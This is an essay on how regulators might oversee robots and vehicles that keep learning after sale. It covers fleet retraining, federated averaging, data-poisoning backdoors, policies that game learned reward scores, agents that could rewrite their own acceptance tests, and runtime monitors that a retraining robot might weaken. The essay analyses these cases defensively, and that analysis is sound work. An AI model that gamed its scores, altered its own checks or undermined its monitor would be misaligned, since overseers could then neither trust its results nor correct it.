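American carmakers don't have to apply for permission, so Congress would have to create that requirement before a plan could exempt them from it. The scholar Yacoub wants makers to get NHTSA's approval before they install autonomous technology in cars for sale, and cites the FDA as a model, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). NHTSA might struggle to review the technology. Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, said the agency lacked the expertise and a testing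 framework (Duke Today, 2018).

Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, doubt that regulators will adopt common rules for all autonomous systems. They expect self-driving cars to stay under car rules and medical AI under device rules, because established systems are hard to change even when a better one exists. If they are right, plans will spread most easily where makers already need permission for some updates. A UN approval authority could agree to a plan when it first approves a vehicle, setting out which kinds of retraining are allowed and which tests each new version must pass.

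The closest existing rule for the delivery robot itself is probably the EU's Machinery Regulation, which already exempts planned changes but lets the manufacturer write the plan and set the criteria for passing.

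## Fleet learning

In fleet learning, the maker collects data from many robots, retrains the model they share and sends it back to all of them, perhaps every week. Robots in daily use keep encountering situations that their maker did not foresee, and recordings of those situations are good training data, so a company that retrains its delivery robots' pedestrian detector once will probably want to do it again.

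### From a near miss to a new model

A robot records far more data than its maker can use. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the experiment with up to 96 robots, a typical attempt at packaging a phone produced about 1.6 GB of data, and each robot made around 100 attempts a day. A maker with thousands of robots would therefore program them to save only certain moments. A delivery robot, for example, might save data when it brakes hard, when two sensors give conflicting readings, or when a remote worker takes control.

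The maker then chooses which recordings to use and labels them with what the model should have concluded or done. A person can draw a box around each pedestrian in an image. Software can label some recordings using later frames, which show, for example, whether a pedestrian at the kerb stepped into the road. If a remote worker took over, their steering can serve as the label.

Engineers retrain the shared model on a mix of old and new recordings because a network trained only on new cases may get worse at old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In June 2026, Canada proposed adding text about this risk to a draft UN document on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

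The maker first tests the new model on computers. Replaying old recordings can show where the new model would have decided differently. In a simulator, the model can also act on its decisions, and the simulated pedestrians can react.

A new model can run alongside the old one on robots in ordinary use, an arrangement often called shadow mode. It receives the same sensor readings, but its output controls nothing. If the old model brakes 10 times in a morning and the new one would have braked 40 times, with nobody in the way on the extra 30 occasions, the engineers have found a fault without inconveniencing customers. However, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new model. If the new model would have gone left where the old one went right, the recording only shows what happened on the right.

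The maker then releases the model in stages, perhaps to 10 robots, then 100, then all 1,000, and stops if something looks wrong.

Tesla described a cycle like this at an investor event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said the company's network sometimes detected a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate object. Tesla collected similar images from its fleet, had people label the car and bicycle together as a single car, and retrained the network. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy said the company had used 221 triggers to gather video for a new vision system and gone through seven rounds of shadow mode.

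Waymo described its own cycle in December 2025. A model called the Critic searches recordings from Waymo's driverless cars for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained driver in simulation and releases it once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Both accounts come from companies with a commercial interest, and neither account gives the share of new versions that fail the tests.

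### Sending model changes instead of recordings

A home robot's recordings may show people undressing or typing passwords. Federated fleet learning keeps the recordings on the robot. Each robot trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changed weights to the maker, which averages them. This also uses less bandwidth, since a few hundred million weights take up less than 1 GB, while recordings of a day of phone packaging take up about 160 GB.

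Google researchers led by Brendan McMahan introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. If machine k trained on nₖ examples and ended with weights wₖ, and n is the total number of examples, the new shared weights are

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

To keep the sums short, suppose a delivery robot's model has only one weight, the distance in metres that it keeps from people, which starts at 1.0. Three robots train on their own encounters:

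| Robot | Where it works | Encounters | Distance it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crowded city centre | 600 | 0.8 m |
| B | Suburb | 300 | 1.0 m |
| C | Beside a school for blind children | 100 | 1.8 m |

The new shared distance is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.96 m

Robot C had learned to give blind children more room, but robots running the shared model now pass them slightly closer than before. A real model could learn different distances for different places, because it has many weights and its inputs show where the robot is. But rare experience still has little effect on the average.

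The method also depends on the robots' reports being accurate. If someone hacked robot B and had it report a distance of 0.1 metres from 9,100 encounters, the shared distance would fall to 0.16 metres. Using the middle value instead of the average would prevent this, since the middle of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.8 is 0.8. But it would also completely ignore robot C when all three reports are accurate, because a robot with unusual experience looks much like one that someone has tampered with.

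Federated learning also makes supervision harder, because if a robot starts hitting people after its model is retrained, neither the maker nor an investigator will have a central copy of the data that caused it.

### What robot fleets have learned

The main fleet experiments of 2026 pooled the recordings centrally. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Most of the team works for AgiBot, which makes the robots. Four of the tasks involved stocking or tidying grocery shelves and fridges. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were making tea, fruit juice and cocktails, and packing shoes into a box.

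The policy had learned from human demonstrations and scored 0.76 on average, where 1 is complete success, with partial credit for each step of the longer tasks. Further training on stored recordings, including failures, raised the score to 0.88. The robots then worked for four hours, about 60 robot-hours, and people took over whenever an attempt needed correcting. A central computer updated the policy and sent the robots a new version every 50 training steps. The final policy scored 0.95.

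*Learning from Fleet Experience* used no human corrections at this stage, although people had supplied demonstrations and corrections earlier. It trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, using 16 robots for three of them, 32 for assembling a stool and 96 for packaging phones. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The largest gain was on a task that involved plugging in a charger, unplugging a phone and putting it in its place, where success rose from 60.0% to 97.5%.

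The training software used failed runs but did not train the policy to imitate them. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end, searched the fleet's successful runs for the ten closest matches, and trained the policy more heavily on what the robots did in those matches. With 16 robots, the success rate for packaging phones reached 86.7% with this step and 64.2% without it.

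Larger fleets generally did better, partly because they collected more data. *SOP* (2026), a system that Wang and colleagues built on, also reports that performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. But small fleets sometimes made the policy worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with eight robots lowered success on both stool assembly and phone packaging. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have produced enough varied successes to match against the failures.

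The learning method also matters. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method in which a second network estimates whether each action turned out better than expected and the policy learns to favour the better ones. When Wang and colleagues tried their own version of RECAP, the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.85. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, success on phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 75.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rival teams ran both tests, so the results are weak evidence about RECAP, but they suggest that retraining on a fleet's data does not always improve a policy.

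These experiments show that shared learning works when people are standing by to help. A grocery company has nobody beside each robot to judge whether an attempt succeeded, so it would have to rely on customers, remote staff or another model, all of which make mistakes. The tests were also short. The best result for phone packaging, two failures in 120 attempts, is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. That rate might be acceptable for packing phones, but not for a robot that has to stop when a child is in its way.

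### One fault on every machine

Suppose a retrained model makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 km. A single robot that covers 50 km a day would make it about once in 200 days, and its owner might put it down to bad luck. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would make it five times a day. Waymo's school bus fault spread through a release that reached most of its cars within about a month. But a maker will also notice a pattern sooner if its thousand robots are identical than if they are all different, and it can correct identical robots all at once.

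An average can also hide a loss, as it did for the wheelchair users in the delivery robot example. Wang and colleagues compared several training methods from the same starting policy, and two of them ended with the same average score:

| Policy | Average of eight tasks | Making tea | Packing shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Imitating successful runs and human corrections | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
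| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The imitation method improved the average across the eight tasks by 0.09 but made the robots slightly worse at making tea. The drop may be chance, but a maker that looked only at the average would not have known to investigate it. Tea-making was one of only eight tasks, while a loss in something that happens once in 100,000 km would barely change any average.

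Fleet data are biased towards the places where customers use the machines and the mistakes that someone notices. If hard braking triggers a recording, the maker will collect many cases in which the robot detected a pedestrian late and few in which it never detected one. Retraining on these recordings may therefore reduce late detections but leave the robot just as likely to miss a pedestrian entirely.

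Someone could also poison the data on purpose. In the 2017 paper *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road sign classifier that worked normally except that it mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. Ordinary tests would miss such a fault because the test images have no stickers. An attacker could try to do this to a delivery fleet by staging scenes in front of the robots or bribing someone who labels the images. An April 2026 UN catalogue of AI risks in vehicles includes data poisoning among its 23 entries, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

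### Three million kilometres

Before deploying a new model across a fleet, a maker wants to know how often it fails. The formula for drone test hours also works for distance. After n kilometres without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per kilometre, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

To show that its robots fail less than once per million kilometres, the maker needs three million kilometres without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each covering 50 km a day, would take 60 days to travel that far. If one failure occurred, the fleet would need 4.7 million kilometres, which would take 95 days.

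A maker that releases a new model every week gets only 350,000 km of operation from each version. Even if no failures occur over that distance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8.6 per million km. By the time the fleet had operated for 60 days, the maker would have released eight newer versions. Staged release provides even less evidence at first, because ten robots cover only 500 km in a day. A first day without failures would rule out a failure rate above six per 1,000 km, which is enough to detect a frequent fault such as repeated collisions with lampposts.

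Larger fleets can meet this target sooner. Waymo's fleet, which drove two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week in autumn 2025, could have met it within a week. But fatal crashes are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. At two million miles a week, that would take more than two and a half years.

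All these kilometres also come after release, so they can confirm that a version was safe only once it has been tested on the public.

### Simulation and older evidence

Simulation helps most when the maker breaks the problem into situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 10,000 km, and the maker wants this situation to cause fewer than one collision per million kilometres. Fewer than one in 100 of these encounters can then end in a collision. By the same formula, 300 simulated encounters without a collision would show that the robot meets this target.

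If the limit of one collision per million kilometres were split evenly across 20 equally common situations, the robot could fail in only one in 2,000 encounters of each kind. Testing for that rate would take 6,000 runs per situation, or 120,000 in all, which a company with enough computers could finish well within a week.

The calculation depends on knowing how often each situation occurs and on the simulated children moving like real ones. A fleet can measure the first. The calculation also covers only the 20 listed situations, which probably would not have included the one that led to Waymo's school bus fault.

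Regulators have begun to check the simulators. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, as published by the European Commission, has an annex on judging the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual tests. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, assesses simulation tools when it approves driver assistance that runs on a single end-to-end model. It combines the results with track tests and driving on public roads (Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*).

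The maker can also count some of the distance that earlier versions covered. One statistical approach gives old kilometres a weight, w, between 0 and 1, and requires

new km + w × old km ≥ 3 million

If earlier versions drove 10 million kilometres without a failure and each of those kilometres counts for a fifth (w = 0.2), the maker starts with two million and needs one million more, which takes 20 days. Weekly releases would require a w of about 0.27.

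The weight w is hard to set, especially for an end-to-end model, where retraining might change any behaviour. Shadow mode can show that the old and new models agree 99.9% of the time, but the remaining 0.1% may contain the moments when someone gets hurt. Because the maker benefits from a high weight, a regulator should agree to it before the maker knows how the new model performs.

Near misses could shorten the wait, because they happen more often than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. A delivery robot would need its own measures, and the maker would have to show that fewer near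 misses meant fewer injuries.

With these methods, a maker can test a weekly release fairly well against dangers it knows about, but it cannot rule out within a week a rare fault in the new model that nobody has thought of.

### What approval rules reach

Fleet learning normally ends in a software release, so rules on software updates can cover it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN document that treats a retrained system as a new version also states that regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field.

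This would make Wang and colleagues' method difficult to use on the road, because each policy their computer sent out would count as an update and need validating. A carmaker could still use the method at a test site and release only the final policy.

The rules cover much less of the earlier steps. The update records required by Regulation 156 need not show which moments the cars recorded, who labelled them or what the engineers discarded. Such choices can greatly affect performance. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, switching off the search for matching successes lowered performance by 22.5 percentage points, and sending robots a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500 lowered it by 11.7. An authority that tested only the final model might see that it was worse without learning why, and would miss the decline altogether if its tests left out the affected task.

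The FDA's change control plans describe in advance how a maker will collect data and retrain its models. Vehicle rules have no equivalent yet.

### The Dutch proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different way to supervise AI in vehicles, in a presentation for the UN's working group on the subject. Authorities would audit a maker's AI management system, which would cover how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. Makers would need this system in addition to those already required for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the approach would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for re-approval of model updates.

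The proposal covers the part of fleet learning that release rules mostly miss. An auditor could ask why the robots never record the pedestrians they fail to detect, whether one person can both write and approve the labels, and what happens when a new model improves on average but gets worse in one district. The proposal also recognizes that if nobody can prove a weekly release safe within a week, an authority that re-examined each one would cause delay and learn little about rare faults.

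RDW's *Software updates* explains that the Dutch authority already certifies makers' SUMS, so it has experience with such audits. The proposed system also draws on standards including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI in organisations.

One argument against relying on audits of the maker is that a well-run company can still release a bad model. Waymo had monitoring, a safety committee and a simulator, but its August 2025 software still drove past school buses. An audit can establish that a maker tests its models and keeps records, but the safety of a particular version depends on what the tests covered.

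Management also gets worse over time. In April 2026 the UK proposed adding six organisational risks to the UN catalogue, including safety processes that degrade, poor control of changes, and developers who are not independent of the people checking their work. WP.29's June *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists *process drift* as a risk. An auditor who visits rarely may miss all of these. For automated lane keeping, Germany and the UK proposed in May that makers show at least every three years that their safety management system still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If authorities audited AI management on the same schedule, a maker with weekly releases could send out about 156 models between audits.

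Ending re-approval would also prevent authorities from refusing a specific update before it reaches the road. That seems hard to reconcile with WP.29's 2024 guidance on when AI updates need new certification.

RDW's own practice is stricter than the proposal. Some end-to-end driver assistance systems cannot meet every requirement in Regulation 171, partly because their behaviour has no fixed limits to test against. EU law lets an authority approve them if the maker proves that they are at least as safe as the rules demand. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, who work for RDW, it audits the maker's whole organisation, gives the system a driving exam and asks for statistically relevant results. After approval, RDW keeps monitoring the system with the maker, and software updates require an assessment of their effect on the exemptions.

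An audited AI management system would be useful alongside the approval of updates, but a poor substitute for it. An authority could let routine retraining go ahead under the audited system while keeping a set of tests that the maker never sees. It could require re-approval if a new model did worse on any of these tests or gained a new function. After a serious incident, it could also inspect the training records without waiting for the next audit.

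The proposal is still at an early stage. The UN group discussed AI at a session in Tokyo on 26 and 27 October, and its schedule runs to WP.29's meeting in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 set up the group in 2025 to review existing research and write guidance. The EU's representative insisted at the time that this work should not prejudge whether governments need to draft binding requirements, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

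## Robots that modify themselves

In fleet learning, the maker can test a retrained model before sending it to customers, but a robot that modifies itself can start using a change within seconds, before anybody has looked at it. Researchers have built robots that update their model's parameters while working, practise tasks and score their own attempts, rewrite their control code, or save memories and skills that affect what they do later.

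The experiments described here ran in laboratories or on benchmarks, not in products that customers use. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that most humanoids' models stay frozen after deployment. Some products keep a memory. A robot vacuum, for example, may map a home and use the map to plan its route, but its maker decided in advance what the map can contain and what the robot does with it.

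### Updating parameters during use

At the University of Zurich, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, had a four-rotor drone teach itself to fly faster. It started with a cautious policy trained on a simple physics model, then repeated a cycle:

1. The drone flew a course and recorded how it moved.
2. A small neural network learned the difference between the physics model's predictions and the real movement.
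3. A computer simulated many short flights with the corrected model, starting from the drone's latest real position, and used them to improve the policy.
4. If the drone was following the course well, the system sped the course up, within set safety constraints.

After about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's peak speed had risen from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second without human intervention. In another test, two minutes of training cut by 42% the time the drone needed to inspect several points in a strong wind.

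At 7.3 metres a second, the drone has about 13 times as much kinetic energy as at 2.0. Drone rules depend partly on speed or impact energy, so a drone that learned this way could no longer qualify for its category within minutes, without any new software, unless it had a fixed speed limit.

Robot arms can learn quickly too. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a small model trained to edit the actions of a large pretrained one. With at most ten minutes of data from the robot, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97%, and nobody intervened during training.

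### Practising and scoring attempts

A robot that practises alone needs a way to choose what to try and to tell whether the attempt worked. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, for both. Their robot arm had eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. The end of one task could serve as the start of another, so nobody had to reset the table each time.

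GPT-5.6 Terra looked at the table and worked out which tasks were possible. The software then picked one of them at random, giving each a weight of

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. A task that succeeded 40% of the time had a weight of 0.6, so the arm practised it six times as often as one that succeeded 90% of the time. The minimum kept the arm practising tasks it had mastered, which would show if it was getting worse at them. After each attempt, GPT-5.6 Terra compared photographs from before and after and marked the attempt as a success or a failure.

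The large model controlling the arm stayed frozen. A smaller model learned to make limited corrections to the arm's movements, and the arm used a correction only if a third learned model predicted that it would help.

The average success rate over five runs, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and people had to step in 30 times, mostly because it had dropped something in an awkward position. Stepping in every 12 minutes is fine in a laboratory but would be tiresome at home. People had also supplied 400 demonstrations and the list of tasks.

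*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that selects training examples from its own work. The system adopts a retrained policy only if that policy improves the skills it was trained for. On three real tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

### Writing control code and reward functions

A reward function is a program that scores what a robot does. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents wrote both the reward functions and the training code, at different stages. People first recorded a few minutes of successes and failures. The agents used these recordings to write a program that tells success from failure, along with routines for resetting the scene and limits on where the arms could move. People assessed the results, and the agents could not change these programs afterwards.

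In the second stage, the agents worked without human help on two-armed robots. They read research papers, edited the training code, tried the new policy and studied the recordings. One task was to insert pins into holes 4 mm across. The reward function checked the insertion using camera images, the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agents were told to reach 50 successes in a row. One agent with one robot needed more than an hour and a half to get close to perfect, while eight agents with eight robots needed about 40 minutes.

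*ENPIRE* reports a 99% success rate, counting a robot as successful if it completed the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time would reach the same rate. This comparison is rough because the tries were not independent; the robot could respond to its last mistake. Retries are acceptable when a robot is inserting a pin, but not when a single failure could injure someone, such as when it is carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler.

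### Saving memories and skills

A robot can also change its behaviour while all its parameters stay fixed. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot's control model receives a record of its earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, along with current camera images, so it can choose a different action when the record changes. This improved success on real robots, including on some tasks they had not been trained to do.

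*JustRUA* (2026) tested a library of robot skills. A coding agent wrote four operations (grasp, transport, place and push) as Python programs, with a guide on when to use them. In each of five rounds, a model used the current library to control the robot on a group of benchmark tasks. The agent then reviewed the scores, logs and videos and revised the library. Nobody edited it by hand. The average score rose from 35.4 to 36.4 on the tasks the agent had seen. On the separate evaluation tasks, the average was no better than without the library.

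*JustRUA* shows that a robot can keep rewriting its library of saved skills without getting much better, though other systems have gained more from theirs. Each rewrite can introduce a fault, whether or not it improves the robot. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, agents working on different robots merge their skills into a shared store, so a faulty skill could spread to other robots without anyone retraining a model.

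### When the score is wrong

A robot that learns from a score gets better at whatever the score measures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a model that evaluates robots from camera images, scored each attempt. The team then tested the policies on a real arm.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
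|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of what happened | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer's scores had worked. Robometer also looked accurate in simulation, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of the failures, the arm achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

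The mathematics explains why both outcomes became more common. If training limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, the best policy gives each outcome a share proportional to

old share × e^(r/β)

where r is its score and β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose the arm opens the right drawer 10% of the time, the wrong one 10% of the time and neither 80% of the time. If opening either drawer scores 1.1β more than opening neither, both outcomes get three times the weight. The proportions become 30 : 30 : 80, so the arm now opens each drawer 21% of the time. Success has doubled, and so has the mistake.

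Luo, Xu and colleagues were able to remedy this case because they knew which mistake to look for. They edited the images to put back every object that the instruction did not mention, then had Robometer score them again. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. After training with these scores, the real arm succeeded 18.3% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time.

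A policy trained on a vision-language model's scores can earn more and more reward without ever completing its task, as happened with nut assembly in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026).

Programs written by people can be wrong too. For much of the 123-round experiment in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, the testing software treated anything within a sphere around the arm's base as reachable. The robot learned to park with objects at the edge of that sphere, where the arm could not reach them. Hundreds of recorded "successes" were within a millimetre of the edge. People made 113 repairs to the testing software and its surroundings, about two for every change the agent made that passed the automated tests. The robot still never completed its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

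### Lost habits and diverging robots

A home robot might pause before opening a door in case someone is behind it. If the robot is scored on how quickly it fetches things, it may learn through practice to skip the pause, even though nobody told it to.

Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of abilities that matter for safety. They propose measuring how often updates cause such losses. The minimum practice weight that Fang and colleagues used would help with listed tasks, but a habit that is part of many tasks, such as pausing at a door, might not be listed.

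In the 123-round experiment, the robot measurably lost a skill, though not a safety habit. In round 36, the agent's fix for finding the top shelf passed every test and worked well on the robot. Nobody removed the fix, but the problem later came back because other parts of the software had changed and the robot was looking at the fridge from different positions.

Robots that start out identical can also come to perform differently. Fang and colleagues started their five runs with the same model, and by the end the success rates typically differed from the average by about five percentage points. Much of that could be chance, since each rate came from a limited number of recent attempts, but robots would presumably diverge much more over years in different homes. If 1,000 robots each changed their model every night, testing each new model for an hour would occupy 42 test stations day and night.

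### Banning learning in service

The UN's vehicle working party, GRVA, has discussed online learning since at least February 2021. That month it considered Russia's paper *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), which proposed treating AI as ordinary software with no design requirements of its own. CLEPA, which represents car parts suppliers, said regulators did need to address one issue, continuous learning by an individual vehicle rather than by a fleet.

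CLEPA's distinction matters because fleet learning normally produces a new version that somebody can test. If one car learns from its owner's daily drive, an authority may have no such version to examine, and it would find out little about that car by testing another of the same model.

In September 2022, the carmakers' association OICA supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needed approval under Regulation 156 before deployment, according to the session report in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, said makers would have to freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The US expert questioned whether AI needed regulating.

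OICA's position would effectively rule out online learning in approved functions. A car that updated its steering model every five seconds would create 720 new versions an hour, too many for any authority to approve in time.

The discussion continued in May 2023 with *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from the associations CLEPA and OICA. France welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it. The ITU's expert advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning features in cars. Japan raised concerns about what happens to the technology after deployment.

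UN rules do not yet contain such a ban, and WP.29's 2024 guidance does not go that far. In June 2026, the UN group on AI in vehicles asked for an extension to June 2027 to finish its reference document (UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*).

A ban on self-modification after sale keeps test results valid, because the model in use is the one the maker tested. It also restricts robots less than it might seem, because they can learn before release. In *ReSkill* (2026), an agent revised a robot's skills during development and raised average success on ten benchmark tasks from 30.0% to 86.2%. The finished programs then ran without the agent and succeeded in 62 of 80 trials across eight tasks on a real robot.

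But a ban would also stop a drone above a crowd from adjusting to a damaged rotor, which might be the safest thing it could do.

The ban's scope is also hard to define. If it covered only changes to parameters, a robot could still save new skills. If it covered everything a machine stores, it would forbid the robot vacuum's map and perhaps a car's saved seat position. A better rule would cover any stored change that can affect a safety function or a dangerous movement, whether the change is in a model, a program or a map. In the 2023 discussion, the ITU's expert pointed out that updates to map data can also make driving systems perform worse.

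The ban would need technical enforcement as well. *Skill2Real* (2026) freezes a robot's skills before it starts work in the real world, partly through a written instruction telling the agent not to save new skills or revise old ones. An instruction is reasonable in an experiment, but an agent may not always follow it, so a regulator should ask the manufacturer to make the skill library read-only.

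### Approving limits in advance

A regulator could instead approve the learning process and its limits before sale, much as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). This is difficult because a PCCP requires the maker to describe the changes, and a self-modifying robot will generate them itself.

The arm that Fang and colleagues trained would be a fairly good candidate for such a plan. The plan could list the arm's eight tasks, state that the main model stays frozen, and limit how much any movement can be corrected. It could also require the arm to return to its original model if its success rate on any task fell below a set level. The maker would not know in advance which corrections the arm would learn, but an examiner could test what happened when every correction was at its limit.

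Describing a coding agent's changes is much harder. A maker could state that the agent may edit the training code but not the speed limit, as in *ENPIRE*, but that would only specify where the changes will be, without describing what they will do. It would probably be too vague for the FDA, which expects a limited number of specific changes. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, says in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities should guarantee enough explanation of how AI systems work, especially if they use self-learning tools. But if an agent keeps changing its program, an explanation may be out of date within a day.

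Some researchers also want robots to improve how they improve themselves. Under the strict definition in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot also changes its reward code, its training software and the tests that decide which later changes to accept. No plan based on fixed tests could work for such a robot, because the robot could rewrite the tests. A regulator would have to require that the robot be unable to change them.

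Fixed tests can still fail if the robot takes them often enough. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous changes, and over a year a robot proposes 100 of them. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

To keep that chance to about 5%, the test could pass no more than one dangerous change in 2,000. A robot that gets four updates a year from its maker can use a weaker test than one that tries a new change every night. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as attempts accumulate.

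The 123-round experiment shows that tests can easily be too weak. The software accepted about two dozen changes because they worked on recorded failures that the agent had already seen. When the team reran fresh simulations in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* recommends repeating every comparison and keeping some tests hidden from the agent.

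*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that coding agents can usually return to a saved copy of their work and compare versions easily. A home robot can also restore an earlier model, but that doesn't undo physical damage, such as a vase it broke while testing the new one.

A plan therefore seems workable when a robot can make only small changes of a known kind and cannot alter the tests. If the robot can write any program, the maker can describe only what it must never do, whatever program it is running.

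### Putting a fixed safeguard around the learner

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for a safeguard that checks a complex controller while it works. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, called Simplex, in 2001, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard on it for aircraft. The learned model can change freely, but the safeguard stays fixed, and an authority could approve it separately. The safeguard works in a cycle:

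1. The learned model proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where the machine will be a moment later if it takes that action.
3. The monitor checks whether that position is in the safe set, which contains every state from which a simple backup controller could still avoid an accident.
4. If it is, the machine carries out the action.
5. If not, the backup controller takes over, usually to stop or steer away, until the machine is well inside the safe set again.

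The backup controller only has to prevent an accident, so it can be crude and simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. They don't need to know how the learned model works or how often it has changed.

A similar system has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the pilot, who may have lost consciousness, takes the place of the untested controller. The system is credited with saving more than ten pilots.

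#### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres a second towards a wall. Its backup controller takes 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The monitor checks ten times a second and adds 0.3 metres for sensor errors. It allows an action only if the gap left after the next tenth of a second, in metres, is at least

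0.2v + v² / 4 + 0.3

where v is the robot's speed at that moment.

| Gap now | What the learned model proposes | Gap after 0.1 s | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | Stay at 2.0 m/s | 1.80 m | 1.70 m | Allowed |
| 2.00 m | Speed up to 2.1 m/s | 1.80 m | 1.82 m | Backup brakes |
| 1.80 m | Stay at 2.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 1.70 m | Backup brakes |

In the last case, the robot travels another 1.4 metres and stops 40 centimetres from the wall. The result would be the same however many times the learned model had retrained itself.

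The result does depend on the brakes. If wear reduced braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second per second, the robot would stop only 7 centimetres from the wall. At 1.4, it would hit the wall. Somebody therefore has to test the brakes regularly, even if nobody tests the learned model.

People are harder to allow for than walls because they move. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a child walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second would cover 1.8 metres in that time, so the gap needed would rise from 1.7 to 3.5 metres. If the monitor were designed to allow for any pedestrian walking straight at the robot, it would keep stopping the robot on a busy pavement, so the maker would be tempted to assume that people usually step aside.

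#### What the monitor cannot judge

If the monitor relies on the same pedestrian detector that the robot keeps retraining, the robot can weaken its own safeguard, because the monitor cannot protect a child it does not detect. The monitor should have its own sensors, or at least its own locked detector, and the robot should have no way to change either.

The monitor also cannot detect whether the robot is doing the right thing. An arm that opens the wrong drawer may move slowly and touch nobody, so every movement would pass. If a home robot learned that it could clear a table faster by throwing everything away, the monitor would not stop it from putting someone's heart medicine in the bin. Preventing this requires tests of the task itself.

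Stopping is not always safe. A humanoid may fall if its backup controller cuts the power, and a delivery robot may stop on a railway crossing. Makers need backup controllers that can balance a humanoid, land a drone or move a delivery robot off the crossing, but the more a controller has to do, the harder it is to verify.

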